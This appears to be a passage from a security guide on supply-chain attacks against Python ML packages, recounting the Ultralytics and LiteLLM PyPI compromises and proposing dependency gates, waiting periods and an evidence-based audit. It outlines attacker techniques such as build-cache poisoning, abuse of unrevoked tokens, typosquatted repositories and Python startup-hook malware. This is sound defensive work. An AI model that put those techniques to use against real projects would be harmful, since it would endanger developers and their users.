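In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics' Python package, which many people use to train and run YOLO detectors. The example team could easily have been a victim. Four malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

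PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) identifies two entry points. The attackers got the first two malicious versions published by planting code in a cache that the project's automated build used. The project's normal workflow then published the result with valid records of its origin. The attackers published the other two versions with an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked, and these versions had no such records. Building releases without a shared cache would have blocked the first route, and revoking the token would have blocked the second. A user who required origin records would have rejected only the second pair.

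The best-documented case of 2026 is the second compromise of LiteLLM, on October 21. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a key for one of the company's internal tools, which someone had committed to a public repository on May 27. The company noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The attack then went as follows:

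1. On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and gave full access to every repository.
2. The attacker ran workflows in internal repositories that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
3. On October 21, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from another repository. Unable to get the change approved, the attacker used the owner's token to override the restrictions.
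4. One engineer's token started the release and the other approved it.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds that the substitute repository was called `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. The malicious version reached PyPI by 11:40 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

Revoking the key in May would have closed this entry point. A token limited to filing proposed changes would have kept the attacker out of the release system. An alert on the override could also have helped, because the attacker changed the release system between 10:08 and 11:08, at least half an hour before the release.

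Signing did not stop the malicious October release because LiteLLM's release pipeline, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" it. After an earlier compromise in March, the company had planned build records that would let users "independently verify that a release came from us", according to its blog, but the October release did come from its pipeline. In November, the company replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which removes a secret that attackers could steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could still have it sign a release.

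Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware ran through Python startup hooks. Python runs these hooks whenever it starts, so a training script in the same environment could have triggered the theft without importing LiteLLM. This could have happened even if every checkpoint on the machine was a clean safetensors file. A sandbox run might also have missed the theft, because a trusted model's log, used for comparison, would contain the same activity if both machines had the bad package. In November, attackers used the same technique in two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

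The dependency gate would have protected a LiteLLM user from the March attack. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes, and estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that users of the official Docker image, which pins its dependencies, were not affected.

A lock file does not help if the team updates it during an attack, which is why the gate also has a three-day waiting period. In the installer uv, the setting is:

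```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

Three days would have been more than enough in these cases. The first malicious Ultralytics version was available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits, because security researchers also scan new releases. One of them reported the October version 26 minutes after it was published. The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the waiting period with vulnerability scanning, so that urgent fixes can skip it. An attacker could label a malicious release as a fix, so someone on the team should confirm that a public advisory names that version.

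### How gates stop working

Gates often fail because of how people use them. The three failures below leave signs that the team can count.

**Exceptions that never expire.** The leaked LiteLLM key and the old Ultralytics token both gave access that somebody should have removed. A team can detect this problem by tracking how many exceptions are past their end date and how old the oldest one is. The suppression comment in the team's worker program includes the reviewer's name and the review date but no end date. Adding a line such as `# Expires: 2027-03-01` lets a script fail the build when the date passes. Leaked keys need a much shorter deadline, such as one hour.

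**The scanned version may differ from the deployed one.** A team that scanned LiteLLM's container image under the tag `latest` on October 20 and deployed the same tag the next day could have run an image it had never scanned. Similarly, a package's file on PyPI can differ from the source code that people review, a risk that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* draws from the March attack. A team can detect this problem by counting the files running in production whose hash has no passing scan on record, which should be zero.

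**Skipping a gate for an urgent release.** LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. The week of the attack, it had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous log entries. To detect skipped gates, teams can track the share of releases that lack a passing record from at least one gate, and how long it takes for someone to run the missing check.

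The team will sometimes need to release in a hurry, so it should decide in advance which checks can wait. Hash comparisons take seconds and a second approval takes minutes, so both should always be required. The two-hour behavior tests can run after the release if the previous version is ready to restore. The build system should return to the normal rules automatically, because people forget to switch back after an emergency.

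### An audit based on evidence

The team will answer "yes" if an auditor asks whether it scans its models, so the requests below require it to produce a record or demonstrate the gate.

| Request | Evidence that passes |
|---|---|
| Choose one container running in production | Its hash leads to a build record, a bill of materials and a passing scan of the same hash |
| Choose one installed package on that container | Its version and hash match the lock file |
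| Submit a harmless pickle file to the import gate | The gate refuses it, and the log names the owner |
| Choose one signed model | The verification output shows the expected identity, and the team can show where it got that identity |
| List every exception | Each has an owner, a reason, a file hash or code line, and an end date in the future |
| Show the last leaked key | The provider's log shows when the key stopped working |
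| Show the last urgent release | Records show which checks waited, who approved this and when the checks ran |
| List everyone who can change or override a gate | The list matches the build system's settings, and each override in the log produced an alert |
| Choose one website in the training data | The team can name every model trained on its images |

The auditor should choose the samples, since a team that picks its own will pick ones it knows are in order. The logs also need to be stored where the build system's administrators cannot edit them. In the October attack, the intruder deleted the records of the release runs within 15 minutes of publishing.
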